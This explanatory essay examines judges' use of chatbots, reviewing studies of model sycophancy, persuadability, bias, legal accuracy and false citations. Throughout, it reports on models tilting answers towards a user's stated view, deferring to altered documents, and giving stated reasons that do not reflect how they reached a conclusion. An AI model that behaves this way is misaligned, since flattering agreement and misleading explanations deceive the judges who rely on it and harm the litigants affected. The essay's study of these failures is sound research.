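Suppose a judge is sure of the result in 80 of 100 bail cases and unsure in 20. The judge ignores advice when sure and follows it half the time when unsure. If the judge receives a risk score in every case, the judge follows it in 10 of 100 cases, and a researcher will report a modest effect. If the judge consults a chatbot only in the 20 uncertain cases, the judge follows its advice in 10 of those 20. Advice influences 10 cases either way, but the judge relies on the chatbot much more in each consultation than the risk-score figure would suggest.

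The uncertain cases are also the ones in which a judge is least able to spot a wrong answer. Rejecting a chatbot's answer also takes more effort than ignoring an unwanted risk-score printout, because the judge then has to do the research that he or she had hoped to avoid.

Some judges ask chatbots only questions whose general answer they already know. The record of risk scores may be a reasonable guide for them, since they, like judges given risk scores, have a view of their own when the advice arrives. But JudgeGPT's logs in Pakistan show that judges do ask what they should decide, and neither the laboratory experiments nor the risk-score studies tested advice that people had requested. A court that supplies its own tool could begin to study such requests with little extra work by recording each judge's provisional view before the software answers. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest looking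 for small movements towards the chatbot's answer as well as complete reversals.

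## Whether a chatbot's legal answer follows the wording of the question

Some judges who published their questions to chatbots had worded them to favour one answer. Judge Chitkara in India asked about bail for people who had "assaulted with cruelty", and Judge Munir in Pakistan listed only the facts that supported release. If a chatbot is sycophantic, its answer to such a question partly repeats the judge's own view. Researchers have measured sycophancy in more than a hundred models, mostly with questions unrelated to law.

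### Why models learn to agree

Researchers mostly trace sycophancy to training on human ratings. Suppose a user writes that a lease is void and asks why, and a rater compares two answers, one listing reasons and the other explaining that the lease is probably valid. A rater who shares the user's belief, or who can't check the law, may prefer the list of reasons. Thousands of such choices can teach the model to agree with users.

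Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested versions of four open models saved at different points in training to find where the tendency appears. Parikh asked the models whether one of two reasonable options was better, such as two names for a cat, and in some prompts the user first announced a choice ("I've settled on Luna"). Training after the pretraining stage made all four models agree more with the announced choice. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the largest increase came from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which raised the effect of announcing a choice from 19 percentage points to 42. Training on preferences therefore strengthened a tendency that was already there.

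### Leaning one way, the other way and neither

To measure sycophancy, researchers ask a model the same question several times and change only what the user seems to think. In the invented bail case, a judge could ask whether the file supports detention, ask again after writing "I think he should be detained", and ask once more after writing "I think he should be released". If the model answers yes when the judge favours detention and no when the judge favours release, its answer depends on the judge's stated opinion. A model that answers yes all three times isn't following the judge, though it may still be wrong.

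Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the comparison between opposite leanings into a score:

score = log₁₀(share giving an answer when nudged towards it ÷ share giving it when nudged away)

If a model answers yes 80% of the time after a nudge towards yes and 40% of the time after a nudge towards no, the ratio is 2 and the score is 0.3. A score of 0 means the nudges made no difference. A negative score means the model answered yes less often after a nudge towards yes than after a nudge towards no.

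The researchers tested six models from 2025 and early 2026. On moral disputes from Reddit, all six followed the nudges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average score, 0.13 (a ratio of about 1.3), and Mistral Large 3 had the highest, 0.52 (about 3.3). The effects were larger when the models had to choose the better of two written answers. Mistral averaged 1.35 on that task, a ratio of 22, but this figure is inflated by one wording on which it scored 5.97, apparently because it never gave the favored answer when nudged the other way. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add a millionth to each share, so a single zero produces a score near 6. The average covers twelve wordings, so that one probably accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.35.

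How firmly the user spoke also affected the answer. On the same task, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.28 to 1.83 when an instruction to consider an answer used "certainly" instead of "maybe". Nudges phrased as questions had little effect on the model.

The questions in that study had no agreed answers, so the score can't show whether following the user made an answer better or worse. Seo and colleagues used about 42,600 factual questions with one right answer each. They put them to 14 models that anyone can download, with no opinion from the user, a correct opinion or an incorrect one. Two of their measures matter most here:

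- The *sycophancy rate* starts from the questions a model got right when asked alone. It is the share of these that the model got wrong once the user suggested a wrong answer, and it averaged 19.5% across topics.
- The *correction rate* starts from the questions a model got wrong alone. It is the share that the model got right once the user suggested the right answer, and it averaged 52.8%.

Models therefore followed good suggestions more often than bad ones, but the two rates come from different questions, and a model is easier to sway when it doesn't already know the answer. Difficulty also made a large difference to the sycophancy rate, which was 9.1% on the easiest history questions and 41.5% on the hardest. An obscure point of local law is likely to be hard for a model too, and judges have the most reason to ask about such points.

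In this experiment, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the subject, an expert in something else or not an expert. This casts some doubt on the Colombian Constitutional Court's conclusion that ChatGPT had answered a "judge" and a "law student" differently because of their roles. But *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports that the user's role did affect sycophancy, so the matter is unsettled.

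Accuracy fell most, from 57% to 28%, when users wrote that "we think" a wrong answer was right and asked what "we" think. Chambers and appeal panels naturally write this way. However, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, users who ask what "we" think are partly asking for the group's opinion, so some of the drop may not be sycophancy.

### Newer models and "right?"

Developers have worked on this problem, and Parikh's results for 106 models released up to October 2026 show uneven progress. Older models were slightly more likely to agree that Luna was better when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked "Is Luna the better choice?", but most newer models were less likely to. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol agreed 28 percentage points less often. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the plain question, however, agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of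 the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna shifted in both directions, agreeing 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often after the user announced a choice.

Sounding unsure did not help either. Of the models, 103 agreed more when the sentence ended with "maybe?" than when it ended with "right?". A developer who tested only for "right?" would think the problem solved, but a chatbot might still just agree with a judge who wrote "I'm inclined to detain him".

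These were personal decisions, though, and half were matters of taste. An owner's liking for a name is a good reason to choose it, so a model isn't clearly wrong to give weight to the owner's choice. But a judge's inclination to detain someone is not evidence that the person will flee, so we can't infer from the 24 points how far a chatbot would follow a judge on bail.

A user may influence a model more by arguing a case than by stating a preference. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that 13 models mirrored the user's side on a median of 50.0% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and 78.9% when the user argued for a position. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 7.9% of topics when the user argued, which suggests that developers can train away much of this behaviour.

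### Clients' stories and altered laws

Three studies use legal material to test slightly different things. For *DLawBench*, legal experts wrote two versions of the facts in each of 461 Chinese and US court cases, one that the client believes and one that the court found. A simulated client tells the client's version to a model acting as the lawyer. The model can ask questions for up to ten turns and then writes a memo, which other models grade against the court's version.

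GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, picked up 84% of the facts but handled only 58% of them properly, meaning it kept, corrected or questioned the client's account as the court record required. The gap could be much wider in a single case. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 picked up 95% of the facts but handled only 10% properly. It built its memo on the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus.

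The researchers interpret such gaps as a sign of sycophancy, but a model that didn't know employment law would leave the same gaps. To tell these explanations apart, they would need to test the model with a second client who believed the opposite about the same case. Lawyers, unlike judges, are also supposed to help their client's side. The result is most relevant to a judge who pastes in one party's brief and asks for an analysis of the dispute.

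Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested whether models defer to the documents they are given. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents in which the researchers had altered details such as dates, exceptions or the relationship between provisions. The alterations pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it, and the researchers told the models they could disregard anything that looked misleading.

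| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the altered documents led most of these models to wrong answers. The models that made the best use of correct documents tended to be the easiest to mislead. Even with only a fifth of the material changed, GPT-OSS 20B got 35.7% right, compared with 53.9% when it had no documents.

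"Sycophancy" is a loose description of this, since the user expressed no view. A careful lawyer who received a doctored regulation and couldn't look up the original might also get the answer wrong. The weakness isn't specific to law either. The seven models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and four of them did even worse on medical questions with altered documents. Still, the result is a warning about using a chatbot to check a party's filing. In the Georgia divorce case, two nonexistent precedents probably passed from a lawyer's filing into the judge's order. A model that accepts whatever documents it receives could have approved them if the judge had used it to check the filing.

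### Open to argument, but not to advocacy

Hearing the parties would be pointless if a judge could not be persuaded, but a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate is a bad judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tried to measure how much the choice of advocate matters when a model acts as the judge.

The researchers took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each appeal, and 20 setups of the same or other models then decided who should win. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate would win half the time if only the merits counted. The stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the model that judged. When the strongest advocate faced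 the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won from 63% to more than 90% of the time.

These figures alone don't show that the models were too easily persuaded, because the judge was right to respond if GPT-5.1 raised a good legal point that GPT-4o had missed. Some of the effect came from legal content. When the researchers matched an advocate against a copy of itself that had not seen the arguments from the real case, the one that had seen them won more often in all eight trials, though usually by a small margin.

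Other evidence suggests that style influenced the judging models. Two law graduates compared the written arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1's the most persuasive, but neither rated GPT-4o's the least persuasive, as the models in effect did. The models may have been reacting to features that the graduates considered unimportant. But the graduates' ratings are an unreliable standard, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. No human judges decided the same cases, so it is unknown whether a good advocate would have had less influence on them.

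The order of the arguments is a cleaner test, because it should not affect who wins. When Suttle and Lillis reversed it, the models changed their decisions in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of these changes reflect the ordinary randomness of chatbots. When given no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its more common answer 92% of the time, so two runs of the same question would differ in roughly 8% to 15% of trials. The 11% of decisions it changed when the order was reversed may therefore have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97% of the time, so two runs should differ in at most 6% of trials, but it changed its decision in 18% when the order was reversed.

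The 58% figure is for GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, which was also among the models least affected by the quality of the advocate. The advocate's quality seems to have mattered little because the model could hardly distinguish between the arguments. A court that chose a tool because it was hard to persuade could end up with one that has the same weakness.

Judge Rodriguez suspected that his AI draft used the plaintiffs' constitutional test only because they had filed more briefs. The experiment gives this suspicion limited support. The advocate who made more separate points won slightly more often before 15 of the 20 judges, but the one who made fewer won more often before Gemini 3 Pro.

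The researchers worry that parties with better lawyers or more powerful AI would gain a systematic advantage, according to The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds*. Such parties already have an advantage before human judges. It could grow if judges and lawyers used the same model, because lawyers could test their briefs on it and learn what works.

None of these studies used questions that sitting judges had written. The closest available material is probably the log of JudgeGPT, the assistant that Pakistani judges used in the randomised trial. Researchers could take real prompts from it, reword them to favour the opposite conclusion and count how often the answer changes. This would cost little and would not affect any litigant.

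### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

Suppose a judge is 70% sure of a decision, and such judgments are right 70 times in 100. The judge tells a chatbot the decision and asks if it is correct. The chatbot agrees in 63 of the 70 cases where the judge is right (90%) and 6 of the 30 where the judge is wrong (20%). The judge is therefore right in 63 of the 69 cases where the chatbot agrees, so its agreement should raise the judge's confidence to 91%.

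Now suppose that the chatbot is sycophantic and agrees 70% of the time even when the judge is wrong.

| Chatbot agrees with a wrong judge | Cases of agreement | Judge right when it agrees | Judge right when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 69 | 63 of 69 (91%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| 70% of the time | 84 | 63 of 84 (75%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Agreement from the sycophantic chatbot should raise the judge's confidence only from 70% to 75%. A judge who mistakes it for the more independent one will feel 91% sure but be wrong a quarter of the time. Experience won't easily correct this mistake, because both chatbots behave identically whenever the judge is right, and judges seldom find out when they were wrong.

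If the sycophantic chatbot disagrees, the judge's confidence should still fall from 70% to 44%, a much bigger change than its agreement would justify. A judge who has revealed a view should therefore take the chatbot's objections seriously and give its approval little weight.

Nobody knows the real percentages for judges' questions. The 70% is not absurd, since models in Seo and colleagues' experiment gave wrong answers 72% of the time when the user introduced a wrong suggestion with "we think". But that was the most harmful of the 21 wordings, and the models' wrong answer was not necessarily the one the user had suggested.

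### Keeping the judge's view out of the question

The obvious remedy is for judges not to tell the chatbot what they think. This is harder for judges who have followed the advice to decide first, because they already have a view they might reveal by accident. They should write their provisional decision in a private note and keep it out of the prompt.

The wording of a question can affect a chatbot's answer even when the question expresses no opinion. Parikh asked about the same choices in three neutral ways. Models answered yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the question also named the alternative, and 71% to "Should I go with Luna?" By analogy, "Should I release him?" might get a yes more often than "Is release better than detention?", though no one has tested this with bail. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites evidence that models' readings of legal terms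 also depend heavily on phrasing. Judge Newsom's request for "the ordinary meaning" of a phrase favoured neither party, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that the request assumed one correct meaning exists.

Even if a judge hides their own opinion by wording a question neutrally, the answer may reflect the model's leanings. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and found that their advice could drift towards positions the models themselves favoured.

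A chatbot given both parties' accounts can still favour one of them if the judge reveals a preference. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote up 60 disputes over matters such as inheritance, loans and child custody. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. For GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, swapping the labels shifted support for a party by an average of 9.3 on a logarithmic scale of odds, enough to raise the probability of siding with that party from about 1% to 99%.

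Replacing the labels with "Person D" and "Person Q" removes the cue. Christian and Mazor also showed each model the answer it had given without the cue, then asked it to decide with the cue restored. GPT-4.1 kept to the earlier answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A judge should therefore read the answer to the anonymous version rather than ask the chatbot to take that answer into account.

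### Telling the chatbot to be independent

A short instruction telling a chatbot not to be sycophantic does not work reliably. It made GPT-4.1 side against the user in the disputes Christian and Mazor studied. In Bhalla and Gligorić's experiment, it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and two Claude models more likely to contradict the user.

Longer instructions have done better. *FIGS* (2026) tested a prompt with rules about holding a position under pressure and drawing proportionate conclusions. In long conversations, the prompt reduced GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 24.9%. A colder version reduced sycophancy further but made the models worse at acknowledging users' feelings, which few judges would mind. Because these models are recent, the result is more relevant to courts now than the failures of GPT-4.1. A court that supplies its own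 tool could build in such instructions so that judges don't have to remember them.

Bhalla and Gligorić had the most success with a prompt that made the model consider the opposite. It gave ten worked examples in which a model identified the user's assumption, worked out what it would answer if the assumption were reversed, and only then answered. On debate questions, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain. But Gemma 3 4B still followed the user somewhat, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against users, did so more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence under the same prompt, so the prompt had not simply made it ignore what the user said.

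Judge Braswell's habit of asking for contrary views is similar but tests something different, because a chatbot can list the arguments for release and still agree with a judge who favours detention. Asking the whole question again in a new conversation, this time leaning towards release, would show whether the chatbot's conclusion changes.

### Asking again, and asking other models

Repeating a question, as Judge Newsom did, reveals randomness but not sycophancy. In the mock appeals, a judge who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same question ten times would have seen almost perfect consistency, yet reversing the order of the arguments changed nearly a fifth of its decisions. A judge learns more from repeating a question if they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments.

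Continuing the conversation may make a chatbot easier to sway. Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against its own earlier decision. It switched sides in 11% of trials when the argument came in a new conversation that didn't mention the decision, and in 55% when the argument came as the user's reply to the decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little difference (7% and 10%), and GPT-5.1 switched slightly less often when the conversation included its earlier decision. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, found that follow-up questions reduced flattery but made some models align more closely with the user's moral position.

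Consulting a second chatbot helps a judge less than consulting a second judge would. In *Why LLMs Give In*, sycophancy varied much more between questions than between models. In single exchanges, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 67 times as high for an unusually prone question as for an average one, and 3.2 times as high for an unusually sycophantic model as for an average one. Different models thus tend to give in on the same questions. When two sycophantic chatbots agree with the judge in the worked example, confidence should rise to 79% if their mistakes are unrelated, but not as high if they tend to give in on the same questions.

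*Why LLMs Give In* also reports that grounding, or giving the model reliable material to work from, reduced sycophancy. For a judge, this means supplying the statute and the case file. Molfetta and colleagues' altered documents show why someone must first check that both are genuine and current.

A judge with time could combine several of these remedies. In the bail case, the judge would give the chatbot both lawyers' submissions, labelled A and B, with the full attendance record, and ask what the file supports without mentioning a provisional view. The judge would then repeat the question in a new conversation with the submissions in reverse order. If the answer changes, the judge should disregard both versions. If it stays the same, it could still be wrong, but the order of the submissions probably didn't cause it.

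No study has tested whether judges would follow such a procedure or decide better with it, and few could complete it during a bail hearing that lasts minutes. A court's own software could handle most of the steps by removing the labels, running the question in both orders and showing the judge any disagreement between the results before giving an answer.

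## How accurate and even-handed chatbots are on legal test cases

A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the judge asks a neutral question. But deferring to its advice does harm only when that advice is worse than the judge's own view, so the judge's error rate matters as much as the chatbot's. Two recent experiments compare them by giving language models cases that US federal judges had decided in earlier research.

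### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) took its test case from an appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether an army chief who had supplied forces that committed atrocities was guilty even if he had not "specifically directed" his help at their crimes. In 2016, Spamann and Klöhn had given the case to 31 federal judges, varying the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, and others one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. His character had little or no bearing on the legal question.

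Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each of the four versions 25 times. The percentages below are calculated from the differences they report.

| Defendant | Earlier ruling supports | GPT-4o upheld the conviction | Judges upheld it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 96% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 80% | 83% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 72% | 88% |

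The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character had no detectable effect. The opposite was true of the judges, who upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93% of the time and the sympathetic defendant's 56% of the time.

Posner and Saran are generous to conclude that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. It upheld the conviction in 76% of runs even when the precedent pointed the other way, while 91 law students given the same case did so only about 60% of the time. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so GPT-4o was free to reject it, but these results show only modest adherence to precedent. Most of the contrast with the judges also comes from the first row of the table, and only about a quarter of the 31 judges saw any one version of the case.

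The judges had an hour for papers that included a very long trial judgment, while GPT-4o received a summary of the judgment. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

The reasons GPT-4o gave were not a reliable guide to how it reached its answers either. On the version of the case where it had always upheld the conviction, the researchers told it to decide as a *legal realist*, someone who holds that judges do and should consider the moral and practical results of a ruling. It still upheld the conviction every time, but now defended the result with policy arguments. A judge who finds such an argument in a chatbot's answer can't assume that the argument produced the conclusion.

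Among newer models, the defendant's character affected Llama 4 Scout and, at one of two temperature settings, GPT-4.1, but it did not affect Gemini 3 Pro. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues because it received summaries, but they also report that the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### A car accident and a limit on damages

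The second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), repeated a study in which Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering were $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and the passenger and driver both lived in the other.

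Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. The others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard requires the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5, a 2025 model, gave the answer the researchers considered correct in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy for either side had no detectable effect on GPT-5 or the judges, although it had influenced the judges in the war-crimes case.

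The 200 runs were 25 repetitions of eight versions of one dispute. They show that GPT-5 was very consistent on this problem when given all the relevant law, but not that it would get 200 different legal questions right. The judges also worked alone for 50 minutes, without the clerks who would normally help them.

Other models varied widely on the same dispute:

| Model | Answers that followed the law |
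|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. Repeating the question, as Judge Newsom did with his own question, would not have exposed the error.

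### Is following the rule good judging?

Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures from the expected answer were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of injury, so a judge who chose the accident state may have been using discretion the law allows. Most of the judges (48 of 61) had the South Dakota version, so it strongly affects the headline figure. Their decisions matched the expected answer 46% of the time, compared with 77% for the 13 judges who had the Wyoming rule. GPT-5's advantage is therefore smaller where the right answer is clearest, though 13 judges are too few for a precise estimate.

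Some judges may also have wanted to avoid limiting a badly injured woman's damages. The judges applied the limit in 31% of cases, while the expected answers required it in 46%. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public-policy exception to avoid it. Legal realists would say that such departures prevent unjust results and help the public accept the law. In their first paper, Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, and that few people would think students make better judges than professionals.

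The judges' written reasons weaken this defence. Of the 26 judges in South Dakota who departed from the expected answer, 14 wrote that the passenger and the driver lived in different states. They had used the driver's later address, but the legal test is where people lived when the accident happened. This is a plain mistake, unless the judges were looking for an excuse to reach the result they wanted. The comparison with students is not decisive either, because students may apply a stated rule as well as judges do and still be much worse at assessing a witness or running a trial.

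Bail and sentencing differ from both experiments because the law expects the judge to consider facts about the defendant as a person. Remorse, for example, can properly shorten a sentence even though it is irrelevant to a legal question on appeal. Testing a chatbot's sentencing advice would require checking whether it gives such facts the right weight, which is harder than checking whether it ignores irrelevant ones.

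Posner and Saran discuss a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that appears to favour machines. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, and a statistical model predicted that risk so much better than judges that it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. But most states require bail judges to consider several factors, and sentencing has no later event, such as a defendant's return to court, against which to check the decision.

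The experiments therefore give some reason to trust a model like GPT-5 on which state's law applies, but little reason to trust it on how long someone should spend in prison. On the first kind of question, human review could make the answers less accurate. If the 61 judges had seen GPT-5's answers and overridden every one they disagreed with, they would still have been right only 52% of the time by the designers' standard.

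### Victims, prestige and parents

A model can apply rules correctly and still treat similar people differently. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models from 2025 short scenarios that differed in only one detail, and compared the results with those of earlier studies of people.

In one story, a student lent a classmate her iPad. When the classmate broke it, the models rated the student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale, although the student's actions were the same. People in an earlier study raised their rating by 0.5 points.

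Prestige mostly affected the models' decisions less than it affects people's. In a discrimination suit, the models awarded about 1.6 to 3 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with about 3 times in the human research. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients a sentence about 13 months longer than a receptionist's, compared with a human benchmark of eight months. The difference was under four months for three other models, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. Even DeepSeek's gap isn't clearly a bias, since a court could reasonably think that a doctor betrays more trust.

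Each average is based on only about ten answers, which varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination suit ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Any one of these figures could anchor a judge's own estimate.

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked four small or older models to divide the children's time between divorcing parents under Czech law. One parent had a problem such as heavy drinking, debt or violence. They gave the same problem to the father, Adam, in one version and to the mother, Eve, in another, then repeated the exercise calling the parents "Parent1" and "Parent2". The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem.

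| Model | Adam | Eve | Eve's advantage, in points | Parent2's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All four models gave the mother, Eve, more time than the father. Something other than gender could explain this, because Eve, like Parent2, had taken parental leave and earned less. Comparing the last two columns separates the effect of the names from the effect of these circumstances. The names made no difference for Llama 3.3, added about 5 points for GPT-5 nano and Gemini, and added about 15 for Claude Haiku.

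Claude Haiku's result may be partly a recording error. On average, it gave a violent Eve 68% of the children's time but a violent Parent2 only 30%. The first figure is close to what Adam's share should have been, so the model may have listed the parents in a different order than the software expected. The researchers generally did not keep the full answers, so this is hard to check. They call their findings preliminary and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

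This sort of bias is hard to catch by reviewing cases one at a time. A judge who reads that a mother with a drinking problem should have the children for a third of the time has no reason to object, because the judge doesn't see what the model would have answered for a father in her place. To detect the bias, the court would have to run many cases with the names swapped before giving judges the tool.

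### Invented and misdescribed authorities

The most alarming hallucination rates are now old. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models gave false answers about federal cases between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Around the same time, Magesh and colleagues found rates of 17% to 33% for LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured how often general-purpose chatbots give false case citations. The researchers gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024,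 then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. This may help explain the rise, since models probably saw these cases less often in training than landmark ones. Lawyers and judges also find obscure cases harder to check.

False citations may be a worse problem outside the United States. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that when o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus answered questions from the exam, 66.9% of their references to precedents and 14.8% of their references to statutes were false.

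None of the ChatGPT figures count real cases that a model misdescribes. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested something close to this in October 2026. In each question, the model was given a passage from a US court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and had to pick the right description from a list. In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the right description with one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

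Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a wrong description in 37.8% of these questions, GPT-6 Luna in 67.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81.1%. These are small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the strongest models may do much better. The result is still relevant to a judge who asks for a case supporting a point that no case supports. The error is also common in practice. In 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public list that Demir cites, someone had used a real authority for a point it does not support.

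The error rate of retrieval systems depends partly on how they search. Das and colleagues combined GPT-5 with two search methods and asked both systems about European data protection law and a national civil code. With the better method, 20.1% of answers on data protection and 8.3% on the civil code contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support. With the other method, the rates were 36.2% and 22.0%. The researchers built these systems themselves, so the rates do not describe any commercial product.

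Commercial AI tools did well in Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which tested them on about 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80% for accuracy, and three legal AI tools scored between 78% and 81%. The legal tools scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. Overall, the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The lawyers gave shorter answers, which may have lowered their scores.

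The Vals AI benchmark is better evidence that AI advice can beat a competent lawyer's research than the two judging experiments are, because it covers many questions. But companies could withdraw before publication. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew. Thomson Reuters makes the two legal AI tools that US federal judges reported using most, Westlaw's AI research and CoCounsel, so the scores provide little evidence about the AI answers those judges read.

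### Rarer errors and the judge's attention

As a chatbot improves, checking its citations brings less reward. Suppose a judge needs ten minutes to look up each case. At the rates that Liu and colleagues measured, this is how much checking it would take, on average, to find one false citation:

| Model | False citations | Citations checked per error found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 4 | 40 minutes |
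| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 15 | 2.5 hours |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 81 | 13.5 hours |

A judge who used the mid-2024 GPT-4o could check every citation for weeks without finding an error, and might then see little reason to continue. Stopping might be sensible for low-stakes questions, but a false citation would harm a litigant as much as one from GPT-3.5, and the judge would be less likely to look it up. Sterz and colleagues expect more automation bias with reliable systems, but no experiment seems to have measured how judges' attention changes as a chatbot's errors become rarer.

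Unsupported claims are harder to find when they are spread through a long answer. Das and colleagues' better GPT-5 system made about 18 claims in each answer on data protection, and only 1.5% of its claims lacked support. A reader would have to check about 67 claims, on average, to find an unsupported one.

The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. In an earlier version of the car accident experiment, GPT-4o gave 21 wrong answers in the South Dakota scenario. Some contained warning signs, such as a reference to a Hawaii case of doubtful relevance. But 12 of the 21 used the driver's address from the wrong date, the same mistake that 14 of the judges made. A judge who would make a mistake alone is unlikely to notice it in a well-written answer. Researchers who plant obvious errors could therefore overestimate how many errors judges catch.

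The argument for following a chatbot's advice gets stronger as the chatbot gets more accurate. If it is right more often than the judge, a judge who overrides it on a vague suspicion will usually make the decision worse. Overriding it makes more sense when the judge has a specific reason, such as a document the chatbot did not see or a source that does not say what the chatbot claimed.

Software could help by directing the judge's attention to doubtful answers. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a cheap second model and accepted an answer only when the two agreed. This cut the share of questions with a wrong citation from 18.4% to 9.4%, but raised the share sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. The remaining errors are the most dangerous for a busy judge, because both models agreed on the wrong answer.

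Liu and colleagues also tested AI as a citation checker. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors in a collection of legal excerpts. It caught 83.2% of misdescribed holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A court that used the checker routinely would probably see a larger share of false alarms, because about a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors, far more than in most real rulings. Judges would then have to scrutinize the checker's warnings as well as the chatbot's answers.

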